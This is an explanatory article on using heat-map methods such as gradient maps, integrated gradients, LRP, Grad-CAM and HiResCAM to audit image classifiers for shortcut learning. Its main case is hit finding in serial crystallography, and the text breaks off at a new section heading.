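# Using heat-map explanations to audit image classifiers in scientific experiments, with hit finding in serial crystallography as the main case

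## Hit finding, heat maps and why a classifier is audited

A heat-map audit is a check on an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The auditor computes a heat map, an overlay that scores each region of an image by its supposed importance to the classifier's output, and then checks whether the high-scoring regions match the part of the image that should determine the category. This check matters most when the classifier decides which data an experiment keeps, as in serial crystallography, an X-ray technique that records far more images than anyone can use.

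### A stream of crystals

Crystallographers work out the atomic structure of a protein by growing it into crystals and recording how the crystals scatter X-rays. Because a crystal is a regular lattice, it scatters X-rays strongly only in certain directions, and the detector records a pattern of small bright spots called Bragg spots. Crystallographers use the positions of the spots to determine the lattice and its orientation, which is called indexing, and get information about the atoms from the spots' brightness.

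Serial crystallography collects this information from many tiny crystals instead of one large one. Researchers developed it for X-ray free-electron lasers, which emit extremely intense pulses lasting tens of femtoseconds. A pulse destroys the crystal it strikes, but it is so short that the detector still receives a pattern from the intact lattice. This effect is usually called "diffraction before destruction" (Rahmani, Nawaz and colleagues, 2023, *Data reduction for X-ray serial crystallography using machine learning*). Each pulse produces one frame (a single detector image), and the next pulse needs a fresh crystal. Ke, Brewster and colleagues (2018) estimate in *A convolutional neural network-based screening tool for X-ray serial crystallography* that a full dataset takes between a hundred and a hundred thousand diffraction patterns.

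Most pulses hit no crystal. *Megahertz serial crystallography* (Wiedorn, Oberthür and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment at the European XFEL, a free-electron laser near Hamburg. A thin liquid jet carried the crystals through the beam at 50 to 100 metres per second. The team recorded 3,215,616 frames for one protein, an enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. Only 14,445 frames, about 0.4%, were hits, meaning they showed diffraction from a crystal. The software could index 12,474 of the hits, which allowed them to go on to the next stage.

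That hit rate is at the low end. The same team got 3.4% with lysozyme, a standard test protein. *Cheetah* (Barty, Kirian and colleagues, 2014) gives 10 to 15% as typical for very small crystals in solution, with extremes of 1% and nearly 100%, and attributes low rates to the state of sample delivery. The volume of data is a problem whatever the hit rate. The experiment with 0.4% hits ran at 300 pulses per second, and its detector can record up to 3,520 frames per second. *Explainable machine learning for diffraction patterns* (Nawaz, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) uses the 0.4% figure to motivate its own work and adds that the American laser LCLS-II will run at up to a million pulses per second.

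### Two ways to call a hit

The conventional tool is a spot finder, a program that searches each frame for Bragg spots and counts them. Wiedorn and colleagues used Cheetah, which Barty and colleagues describe.

Cheetah first needs a brightness above which a pixel becomes a candidate. A single cut-off for the whole frame often works badly, because the liquid around the crystals scatters X-rays too and lays a diffuse bright band, the water ring, across the detector. One of Cheetah's algorithms therefore sets a separate threshold *T* for each distance *r* from the centre of the beam:

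*T*(*r*) = *m*(*r*) + *s* × *σ*(*r*)

Here *m*(*r*) and *σ*(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the intensity at that distance in that frame, and *s* is a signal-to-noise setting that the user chooses. Barty and colleagues found that values of *s* between 6 and 8 worked well across a range of samples. The program then groups adjoining pixels that exceed the threshold. It rejects groups that are too small, which are probably noise in a single pixel, as well as groups that are too large and diffuse or that barely rise above their surroundings. Each remaining group counts as a spot, and a frame with enough spots counts as a hit.

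The experimenter chooses how many spots make a frame a hit. Wiedorn and colleagues set the minimum at 20 for lysozyme, which fits Barty and colleagues' experience that their indexing software needed more than 20. *Enhanced X-ray diffraction of in vivo-grown μNS crystals by viscous jets* required more than 15, and *Development of a dose-limiting data collection strategy for serial synchrotron rotation crystallography* accepts three. A frame with a dozen spots would count as a hit only in the last of these experiments.

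Ke and colleagues had a person label the frames by eye instead. A frame with ten or more visible spots counted as a hit, one with four to nine as a "maybe", and one with fewer as a miss. They did not require a hit to be indexable, because a frame that the software cannot index can still show, for instance, how disordered the crystal is. Nawaz and colleagues later checked two of these datasets and found that 90% of the labelled hits could be indexed, so the choice of criterion made only a modest difference there.

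A convolutional neural network learns from such labels without listing any spots. The one Ke and colleagues built is small enough to follow from start to finish, and its parts appear by name in heat-map formulas. Its input is a square of 720 × 720 pixels around the beam centre. The network first applies convolution, sliding a 3 × 3 grid of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new image, called a feature map, which is bright wherever the local pattern resembles the pattern of weights. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the map by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.

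Four rounds of this follow one another, each with more grids than the last. They end in 32 feature maps of only 3 × 3 cells, or 288 numbers in all. For each category *c*, a final layer forms a weighted sum of the 288 numbers, the class score *y*ᶜ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᶜ = exp(*y*ᶜ) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ʲ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the categories, so the probabilities add up to one. Ke and colleagues add the probabilities of "hit" and "maybe" and keep the frame if the total exceeds the probability of "miss".

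Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the probabilities are from the human labels. The training program uses the gradient of the loss, its rate of change with respect to each weight, to determine which way to adjust that weight. The same calculus gives the rate at which a score or the loss changes with each pixel or feature map, and many heat maps show these rates.

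Nobody tells the network what a Bragg spot is. Ke and colleagues regard this as the method's chief benefit, since neither spots nor the artefacts that resemble them have to be defined in advance, and on all five of their datasets the network recovered more of the expert's hits than a spot finder did. It also makes the result harder to check. As *Robust image descriptor for machine learning based data reduction in serial crystallography* puts the contrast, spot finders accept or reject a frame by locating and counting spots, while learned classifiers do without the locations. A crystallographer who doubts a spot finder can go through its list of positions and compare them with the frame. Ke and colleagues' network returns three probabilities. (Networks that analyse individual spots also exist, among them BraggNN and PeakNet, both of which *Discrete Wavelet Transform for Serial X-ray Crystallography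 Image Segmentation* (2026) cites.)

### What a test score leaves open

Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy on frames held back from training. This can mislead when hits are rare. With hits as rare as 0.4%, a program that called every frame a miss would be right more than 99.5% of the time but would never find a crystal. *Machine learning for the classification of serial electron diffraction patterns* (2025) describes a similar failure. A network that had to pick out a rare type of simulated pattern first reached high accuracy by assigning every pattern to the common type, and its developers had to rebalance the training examples. Separate error rates for hits and misses reveal this failure without a heat map.

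A shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the signal the classifier should detect, is harder to find. Ke and colleagues took the first 2,000 frames of each experimental run and split them at random, with 50% for training, 20% for tuning and 30% for testing. Random splits like this are common, and they ensure that the test frames share a detector, beam, sample and delivery system with the training frames. Any shortcut that works on the training frames will therefore probably work on the test frames too.

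In LG36, one of Ke and colleagues' datasets, many of the misses show neither Bragg spots nor a water ring, because the jet had missed the beam. A classifier could label all of those frames correctly from the missing ring alone, and it would do equally well on test frames from the same run. Nothing indicates that their network did this, and their heat map suggests that it did not, but its accuracy would have looked much the same if it had.

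They did run into a related problem. When the images had only a simple contrast adjustment, the network succeeded on 69% of frames from one type of detector, compared with 91% after a step that evened out the background. They believe that without this step, artefacts and background dominate the training.

Accuracy on familiar data can also fail to separate a better classifier from a worse one. *DeepFreak* (2019) compares several classifiers on simulated and real diffraction frames. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 98.45% on the simulated frames, and a convolutional network scored 98.5%. On real frames, the forest scored 86.81% and the network 94.51%. Changing the detector can reduce accuracy far more. A network that Ke and colleagues trained on frames from one type of detector succeeded on 92% of test frames from that type, but on only 12% of the LG36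 frames, which came from another. This drop shows that the 92% success rate depended on the detector as well as the network. It does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since the spots themselves look different on the two detectors.

All this would matter less if every frame were kept, because someone could rerun the search with better software. Ke and colleagues wrote in 2018 that archiving everything was still possible, but they expected facilities would eventually have to discard some data as they collected it. Some publicly archived data is already reduced. The four datasets in *Serial femtosecond crystallography datasets from G protein-coupled receptors* contain only the frames that Cheetah classified as hits, about a twentieth of the original volume.

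When images are deleted during the experiment, discarding a hit is much worse than keeping a miss. A kept miss wastes some storage until a later program removes it, whereas a discarded hit is lost permanently and leaves no trace in the remaining data. If a shortcut caused the error, the lost hits may also share a feature, such as a weak water ring, and losing them could skew the remaining data as well as reduce the amount.

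### The inference auditors draw

An auditor can inspect a heat map as well as the score. Ke and colleagues made a gradient map for a single LG36 frame, which shows how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. They kept only the pixels whose gradients stood out most from the average. These pixels covered the general area of the Bragg spots and some of their surroundings, but apparently not the water ring. Nawaz and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their average gradients, sums them and overlays the result on the frame in colour. They describe the highlighted regions as "encompassing Bragg peaks".

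When the heat map lies on the spots, people usually conclude that the model uses the spots. That conclusion depends on two separate claims both being true.

One requirement is that the heat map be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually uses. The map comes from a second computation, with its own averaging, cut-offs and rescaling, which might favour bright or sharp-edged places whatever the model does with them. In a good hit, the Bragg spots are the sharpest bright features in the frame, so a procedure that merely traced contrast would highlight them too. The map would then reassure the auditor even if the model relied on the water ring.

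The other claim, about the image, is that the marked region contains the intended signal and nothing else that could explain the output. This can be false even when the map is perfectly faithful. Each cell in the last feature maps of Ke and colleagues' network corresponds to a patch of the frame roughly 240 pixels across (720 divided by three), whereas a Bragg spot on the detector that recorded LG36 typically covers fewer than ten pixels in total. A highlighted patch of that size would contain spots, but also the liquid scattering between them and perhaps the edge of a detector tile. Near the beam centre, where the brightest spots tend to cluster, it might also include a streak of diffraction from the jet. If the map marks the whole patch, the auditor cannot tell which of these moved the score.

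Nawaz and colleagues conclude that the network concentrates on regions with Bragg spots and that it encodes both the spots and the background. These statements are compatible, because a network can carry information about the background through its layers without that information affecting the class score. But the background could also affect the score a good deal, and their overlays do not show which is the case.

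Misses raise a further problem, because this check depends on seeing whether the heat map highlights Bragg spots. A frame is correctly called a miss when it has no Bragg spots anywhere, so there is no particular place for the map to highlight. This matters because frames labelled as misses are deleted.

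## Listing what the classifier should and should not use

Before computing any heat maps, the auditor writes down which features of a frame should separate hits from misses, which should not, and what would count as evidence that the network relies on the wrong ones. Without this list, the auditor can explain almost any heat map after the fact.

If the heat map for a frame with a clear crystal pattern highlights the spots, the network seems to find spots. If it highlights the area around them, the network may be comparing the spots with their background. Even a map that highlights the water ring can be defended, since Cheetah also measures the ring's brightness to set its threshold. On a miss, a blank map could mean that there was nothing to find, and a diffuse map could mean that the network searched everywhere.

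Ke and colleagues interpreted their gradient map similarly, suggesting that the sensitive pixels around the spots helped the network tell diffraction from background. They may well be right. But they had not said in advance how far from a spot a sensitive pixel could lie before they would treat it as a warning sign, so the map was unlikely to provide evidence against the network.

People also overlook things they are not looking for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 20 categories. The network accepts only square images, so software pads oblong photographs by repeating their border pixels. The team inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand and did not notice that the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, whose photographs tend to have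 plain blue sky at the edges. They found this only when a program grouped similar maps. If they had listed the padding as something the network might wrongly use, they could have checked for it directly.

### Three conditions

A classifier can be "right for the wrong reasons", a phrase that Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, use for correct predictions that rest on irrelevant features. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.) For a hit finder, being right for the right reasons comes down to three conditions that an auditor can test:

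1. The output changes when the Bragg spots change. Removing the spots from a hit turns it into a miss, and adding spots to a miss turns it into a hit.
2. The output does not change when other things in the frame change.
3. Both of these hold in the conditions of use, meaning the detector, sample, delivery system and processing software that the classifier will encounter once it starts discarding frames.

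In symbols, let *S* be the spots in a frame, *B* everything else, *N*(*S*) the number of visible spots and *n* the minimum number for a hit. An ideal classifier *D* then satisfies

*D*(*S*, *B*) = hit if *N*(*S*) ≥ *n*, and miss otherwise,

for every *B* that occurs in use. The background appears on the left of the rule but has no effect on the right.

In real frames, a bright background can hide a weak spot, and then a human expert would no longer count it. The classifier should therefore be required to ignore background changes only when they leave the expert's count the same.

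A classifier can meet some of these conditions and fail others. One that adds up evidence from the spots and the water ring responds to the spots, as it should, but also to the ring. One that calls every frame a miss ignores the background, as it should, but finds no hits. Kauffmann and colleagues describe a system that looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product image with images of sound products. At first it missed only 4% of the defective items, but their heat maps showed that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths out the detail the system had relied on, it missed 26%.

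All three conditions concern the classifier's output, and a heat map is only indirect evidence about them. Conditions on the output are useful for misses, which have no spots for a map to highlight. An auditor can say how the output should change when someone adds ten spots to an empty frame, even without knowing what the original frame's map should highlight.

### The label determines the right reason

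The minimum *n* comes from the labels. Ke and colleagues' program keeps maybes as well as hits, so a frame needs at least four spots to be kept. Erasing one spot from a frame with fifty should therefore not change the classification, but erasing all but three should turn the frame into a miss.

The expert inspected only part of each frame, however. Many of the spots in one dataset, L498, cover only one pixel each, so the viewing program enlarged every pixel to a 2 × 2 block on the monitor. Only about 945 × 520 pixels of the frame then fitted on the screen, and the expert placed the beam centre at the bottom middle of this window. The window covered roughly a sixth of a frame from one of the two detectors and an eighth from the other.

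The network's input is 720 × 720 pixels, each combining a 2 × 2 block of the original. It covers more than four times the area that the expert inspected, including a large region below the beam centre. Spots that a heat map highlights in that region are genuine Bragg spots, but they did not determine the label. An auditor can reasonably accept them, because a crystal that produces spots above the centre will usually produce some below it too. Occasionally, a frame will have spots only in the lower half. The expert would have labelled it a miss, so the test score would penalise a network that correctly found a hit.

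The labels also involve judgement. In L498, the expert prioritised candidate spots that clustered near the beam centre and lay evenly around it, and looked for spots stretched along a line from the centre. When Ke and colleagues repeated the exercise for this dataset, they found the boundaries between hit and maybe, and between maybe and miss, somewhat uncertain, so an auditor should not expect a clean switch at four spots there.

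With different labels, the classifier could legitimately have used different features. On the detector that recorded L498 and LG36, the water ring has a grainy texture, and Ke and colleagues' spot finder sometimes counted the grains as spots. If they had trained the network on labels from the spot finder, treating a grainy ring as a hit would have been correct by those labels. The cut-off would also have varied between datasets. Nawaz and colleagues give it as 14 spots for LN83 and 29 for LN84.

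Labelling frames by whether software can index them would change the task again. Nawaz and colleagues could not index a tenth of the labelled hits in LN83 and LN84 with the crystallography program DIALS, so the two kinds of label disagree for those frames. Some frames in both datasets contain overlapping patterns from several crystals, which are harder to index. A network trained to predict indexability would therefore have to respond to the arrangement of the spots as well as their presence. A heat map that covered the spots could look the same whether or not the network used their arrangement.

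### Candidate shortcuts in diffraction frames

A feature can work as a shortcut only if it varies between frames and tends to accompany one of the labels. Ke and colleagues recorded two of their five datasets (L498 and LG36) with the CSPAD, a detector assembled from 64 chips, and the other three (LN83, LN84 and LO19) with the Rayonix, a single continuous sensor. They describe several artefacts from the detectors and the delivery systems, and the table below draws on these to list possible shortcuts. The first five features come from their paper, while overall brightness, run identity and everything in the last two columns are inferences about what a network could do.

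| Feature | Where it occurs | How it could predict the label | What the auditor should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water ring | Frames in which the beam passes through liquid | If the jet misses the beam, there is no ring and no crystal | Fading the ring in a hit leaves it a hit |
| Shadow of the Kapton belt | Half of the pattern in LN83 and LN84, where a plastic conveyor belt carries the crystals | Identifies the delivery system, which helps if pooled runs have different hit rates | Lightening the shadow changes nothing unless it reveals spots |
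| Jet spikes | Occasional streaks near the beam centre in L498 and LG36 | Appear only when the jet is in the beam, and are bright and sharp like spots | Adding a spike to a miss leaves it a miss |
| Detector tile borders | CSPAD frames | Identify the detector, and brighten with the amount of scattered X-rays | Masking the borders changes nothing |
| Dark frames | A group of LG36 frames recorded without any X-rays | Always misses | Correct answers here say nothing about spot recognition |
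| Overall brightness | Every dataset | Changes with the X-ray pulse and the amount of liquid | Moderate rescaling changes nothing |
| Run identity | Any training set that pools several runs | Hit rates differ between runs | Accuracy within each run is as good as accuracy on the pool |

Ke and colleagues did not mask the tile borders, because doing so barely improved performance. They suggest that the network learned to ignore the borders, which are present in hits and misses alike. This argument is sensible for the borders' presence, but it doesn't cover their brightness. Border pixels pick up extra X-rays from the gaps between chips, so they should be brighter when there is more scattering, and a network could use that brightness to detect whether the jet was in the beam.

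Many LG36 misses lack a water ring, whereas a crystal carried by the jet will normally come with one. Ke and colleagues do not report how many frames lacked a ring, so suppose that 400 of 1,000 frames have no ring, 400 have a ring but no spots, and 200 have both. The hit rate is then 20% overall, 33% among frames with a ring, and zero among those without one. The ring therefore predicts a hit, even though it contains no diffraction from a crystal.

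The presence of a ring predicts hits poorly on its own. A program that called every frame with a ring a hit would get 600 of the 1,000 frames right and would wrongly keep all 400 of the misses with a ring. Ke and colleagues' network correctly rejected 98.2% of the LG36 misses, which included frames with rings of every strength, so it must have used something besides the presence of a ring. A more plausible worry is that the ring affects close decisions. For example, the network might accept a frame with five faint spots and a strong ring but reject one with the same five spots and a weak ring.

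There is some evidence that information about the ring's strength was available to the network's final layer. Ke and colleagues plotted the LG36 test frames in two dimensions, placing frames close together if the 288 numbers entering that layer were similar. The misses that showed only a ring formed an arc, running roughly from the strongest ring to the weakest, and the dark frames formed a separate cluster. The information about ring strength had therefore survived all four rounds of convolution and the step that evens out the background. The plot does not show how much weight the final layer gave it. The claim that the ring could act as a shortcut in LG36 is an inference from how the data arose, not a finding about the trained network.

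In LG36, a missing ring is a good reason to classify an image as a miss, because there can be no crystal without a jet. This no longer holds if the classifier is used in an experiment where the carrier scatters differently, or if a crystal at the edge of the jet produces spots with very little liquid around it. An auditor who allows the ring as evidence should record that decision and the experiments it applies to.

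### Shortcuts found in other images

Nobody has shown that a hit finder relies on any of the features in the table. But researchers have found classifiers using comparable features in other kinds of imaging, and these cases suggest which features in the table deserve the most attention.

A classifier can rely on a small mark even when most images lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their network with an older type of classifier, which summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on a standard collection of photographs, and they recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier. Heat maps showed that the older classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright mark. When the team removed the mark from a horse picture,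 the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the mark did not affect the network.

Nobody had noticed the mark when the collection became a benchmark. Like the mark, jet spikes appear in only some frames, and a person who skimmed a few hundred might think them too rare to matter.

Run identity has a close counterpart in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability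 that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but ranking those images by hospital alone gave 0.861. When they tested the network on each hospital separately, the AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. On the Indiana images, which came from outside the training data, it was 0.815. Much of the network's apparent skill on the pooled images probably came from recognising the hospital, which is easy for a network to do. One that they trained for the purpose identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

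They then varied the shortcut deliberately. Each new training set drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

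The more useful the hospital became as a clue, the better the network looked on familiar data and the worse it did elsewhere.

Ke and colleagues also trained some networks on pooled datasets. L498 had only 148 labelled hits, the fewest of the five, so a network could have used its detector and delivery system as a clue to an image's category. They put roughly equal numbers of each category in every training batch, but this does not balance the categories within each run. Testing each run separately, as Zech and colleagues did for the hospitals, would show whether pooling had inflated the accuracy.

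Zech and colleagues suspect that shrinking X-ray images to 224 × 224 pixels removes signs of disease and makes networks more likely to rely on other clues. The same concern applies to L498, because Ke and colleagues merged each 2 × 2 block of pixels before training, when many of the spots were already only one pixel in size.

The problem is at its worst when each category comes from a different source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore separated the positive images from the negative ones. The resulting models did well on held-back images but lost half their predictive performance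 on images from a region of Spain.

Heat maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, among other things. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative images, which shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Hit finding could reproduce this design by accident, because some public archives hold only hits. Anyone who trains on them must get misses elsewhere, perhaps from another detector or another day.

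Their study also gives a reason not to rely on outside data alone. Some of the clues, such as the patient's sex and position, were recognisable in both collections and could have supported the score on the Spanish images too. The water ring may cause the same problem, since it appears wherever a liquid jet carries the crystals. A classifier that relied on it could do well in many jet experiments.

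Some shortcuts are spread across most of the image, so a heat map cannot isolate them. In Zech and colleagues' images, an average of about 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% confidence.

Lior Shamir's group looks for such clues by cutting a 20 × 20 pixel square from an apparently blank part of each image and training a classifier on the squares alone. If the classifier beats chance, the background contains information about the label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports accuracy far above chance on numerous datasets, and cites earlier work that found signs of bias in biomedical collections, including lung scans and endoscopy images. According to *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), the effect is much stronger in object photographs taken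 under controlled conditions than in pictures gathered from the internet. This is a concern for serial crystallography, because almost everything stays fixed during a run.

Such results depend on what counts as chance. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) applied the method to breast scans. Networks reached 88.46% accuracy on whole images and up to 75.64% on the small squares, which the paper compares with a chance level of 50%. But one network scored the same 73.08% on squares from every position except the centre. This would happen if it gave every image the same answer and 73.08% of the images belonged to that category. In that case, the best score on the squares would be less than three percentage points above the score for a constant answer, although it is more than 25 points above 50%. Anyone who repeats the test on diffraction frames,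 where misses are usually the majority, should compare the result with the score for always answering "miss".

A detector built on a pretrained network can also rely on irrelevant features of medical images. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector from the internal features of PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of medical images. Again the data came from two sources: 2,597 NIH images, all negative, and 535 images from a public collection that contained both positives and negatives. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two categories, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the negative images from the other source. Heat maps showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had text printed on them. If a hit finder is built on a pretrained network, the list of suspect features should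 include any that the network may have picked up in its earlier training.

An auditor can shorten the list before computing any heat maps by measuring whether each suspect feature predicts the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this for COVID-19 images with "shortcut detectives", networks that each test for a single feature. If a detective's AUC for separating positive from negative images differs significantly from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test revealed differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

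For diffraction frames, some of these measurements would not need a network. The average brightness of each frame, or the strength of its water ring, is a single number, and its AUC against the labels takes seconds to compute. The auditor should compute the AUC separately for each run and again for the pooled data, since a feature can be useless within every run and still identify which run a frame came from. If the AUC is far from 0.5, the network could learn that feature as a shortcut, so it moves to the top of the list. A value near 0.5 does not completely rule a feature out, because a feature that predicts nothing alone may still do so in combination with another.

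## Producing the heat map

After listing the suspect features, the auditor can compute a heat map. Some methods measure how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Others divide the score among parts of the frame, or hide a part and record how the score changes. Two methods can therefore give different maps for the same frame and network without either being wrong, so the auditor should choose one that fits the question.

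In the formulas below, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* and *y*ᶜ is again the class score before softmax.

### Maps made from pixel gradients

A gradient map gives each pixel the value

*G*ᵢ = |∂*y*ᶜ/∂*x*ᵢ|

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if their brightness changed slightly, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) illustrates the difference with a simple regression, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The gradients are *w*₁ and *w*₂ for every input, while the contributions, *w*₁*x*₁ and *w*₂*x*₂, depend on the input. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness gives a map of contributions, usually called gradient × input.

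A toy hit finder shows why this matters for Bragg spots. Suppose a frame has 50 positions that could hold a spot, with *x*ᵢ = 1 where there is a spot and 0 where there is none. The score rises by one for each spot until it reaches ten:

*y* = min(Σᵢ *x*ᵢ, 10)

On a frame with eight spots, the gradient is 1 at all 50 positions, so the gradient map marks the 42 empty positions as strongly as the spots. Gradient × input marks only the eight spots. On a frame with 50 spots, the score has reached its ceiling, and a slight change in any one spot doesn't affect it, so both maps are blank even though the frame is the clearest possible hit. A real network's score levels off more gradually, but its gradients can also shrink when there is plenty of evidence.

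Integrated gradients deals with the ceiling by starting from a reference image, the baseline *x*′, and changing it into the real frame in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*y*ᶜ(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

In the toy example, with an empty frame as the baseline, all 50 spots brighten together as *t* goes from 0 to 1, and the sum of the *x*ᵢ is 50*t*. The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 10, at *t* = 0.2, and zero after that. Each spot therefore gets 0.2, and the 50 values add up to 10, the difference between the frame's score and the baseline's. In general, integrated gradients divides this difference among the pixels. The method requires a gradient calculation at every step from baseline to frame, usually tens to hundreds in total.

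Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share of the relevance of the units it feeds. In a common version, unit *j* with value *a*ⱼ receives

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ + *ε*)] *R*ₖ

where *w*ⱼₖ is the weight connecting unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit receives the values 3 and 1 with weights 1 and −1. Its output is 2, and if its relevance is also 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. The negative share belongs to an input that lowered the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP for the maps that exposed the copyright mark on horse pictures.

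Draelos and Carin note that this version of LRP equals gradient × input with the slope of each nonlinear step replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, that ratio is 1 or 0, the same as the slope, so in a network built from convolutions and ReLUs the two maps should be almost identical when *ε* is tiny. Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently, so an auditor who reports an LRP map should also report which rule produced it.

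All these methods give a value for every pixel, which is attractive when many spots cover only one pixel. But Draelos and Carin warn that pixel-level gradient maps tend to look like white noise and, in practice, barely change with the class they are supposed to explain.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to complex patterns but still preserve some information about position. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th feature map in that layer and *Z* the number of cells in it. The method has three steps:

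1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, ∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
2. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: *L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

Software then enlarges *L* to the size of the frame and overlays it in colour. The map shows where the feature maps that generally favour class *c* are active. Because of the averaging in the second step, these areas are not quite the same as the areas the evidence for class *c* came from.

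A network with a single 2 × 2 feature map is enough to show the problem. Write the map row by row as *A* = [[4, 0], [0, 4]], so that the upper left and lower right cells are active. Let the gradient be [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The averaged weight is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and Grad-CAM gives

0.25 × [[4, 0], [0, 4]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The heat map marks the lower right cell as strongly as the upper left, although the lower right cell's gradient is zero. If the final layer multiplies each cell by a weight and adds the results, these gradients are the weights, and the score is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, plus a constant. Setting the lower right cell to zero would not change the score.

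HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

*H* = Σₖ (∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏ) ⊙ *A*ᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, the product is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which accounts for the whole score apart from the constant.

Suppose that the upper left cell contains Bragg spots and the lower right contains a bright stretch of the water ring. Grad-CAM would wrongly show the ring as contributing to the score. If the gradient were instead 1 at the ring and 0 at the spots, the Grad-CAM map would be the same, and half of its colour would lie on spots that had no effect on the score. Averaging can also hide a change of sign. With a gradient of [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]], the averaged weight is 0.125 and Grad-CAM gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], so the lower right cell appears to raise the score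 when it actually lowers it. HiResCAM gives [[4, 0], [0, −2]].

How much this matters depends on the layers after the last feature maps. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reproduces the calculation of the class score when the feature maps are followed by a single fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Ke and colleagues' network meets this condition if the auditor applies HiResCAM to the 32 maps that enter the final layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee for this network.

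Nawaz and colleagues used two standard networks, ResNet-101 and AlexNet. ResNet-101 averages each final feature map to a single number before the fully connected layer, so every cell in a map has the same gradient. Averaging these gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heat map after rescaling. AlexNet has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, with nonlinear steps between them. Neither method is guaranteed to mark only the relevant cells for AlexNet, so its heat maps are less well justified than those for ResNet-101.

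Guided Grad-CAM tries to recover the fine detail that Grad-CAM lacks. It uses guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map. Whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, guided backpropagation keeps a gradient only if both the gradient and the unit's own value are positive. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply the two pixel by pixel:

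Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged(*L*) ⊙ guided backpropagation

The result can pick out individual spots inside a highlighted cell. The cell determines which area is visible, but the detail inside it comes from a method that partly redraws the image, according to work that Draelos and Carin cite. A sharp outline around a spot is therefore weak evidence that the network used that spot rather than nearby scattering from the liquid.

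### How much of the frame one cell covers

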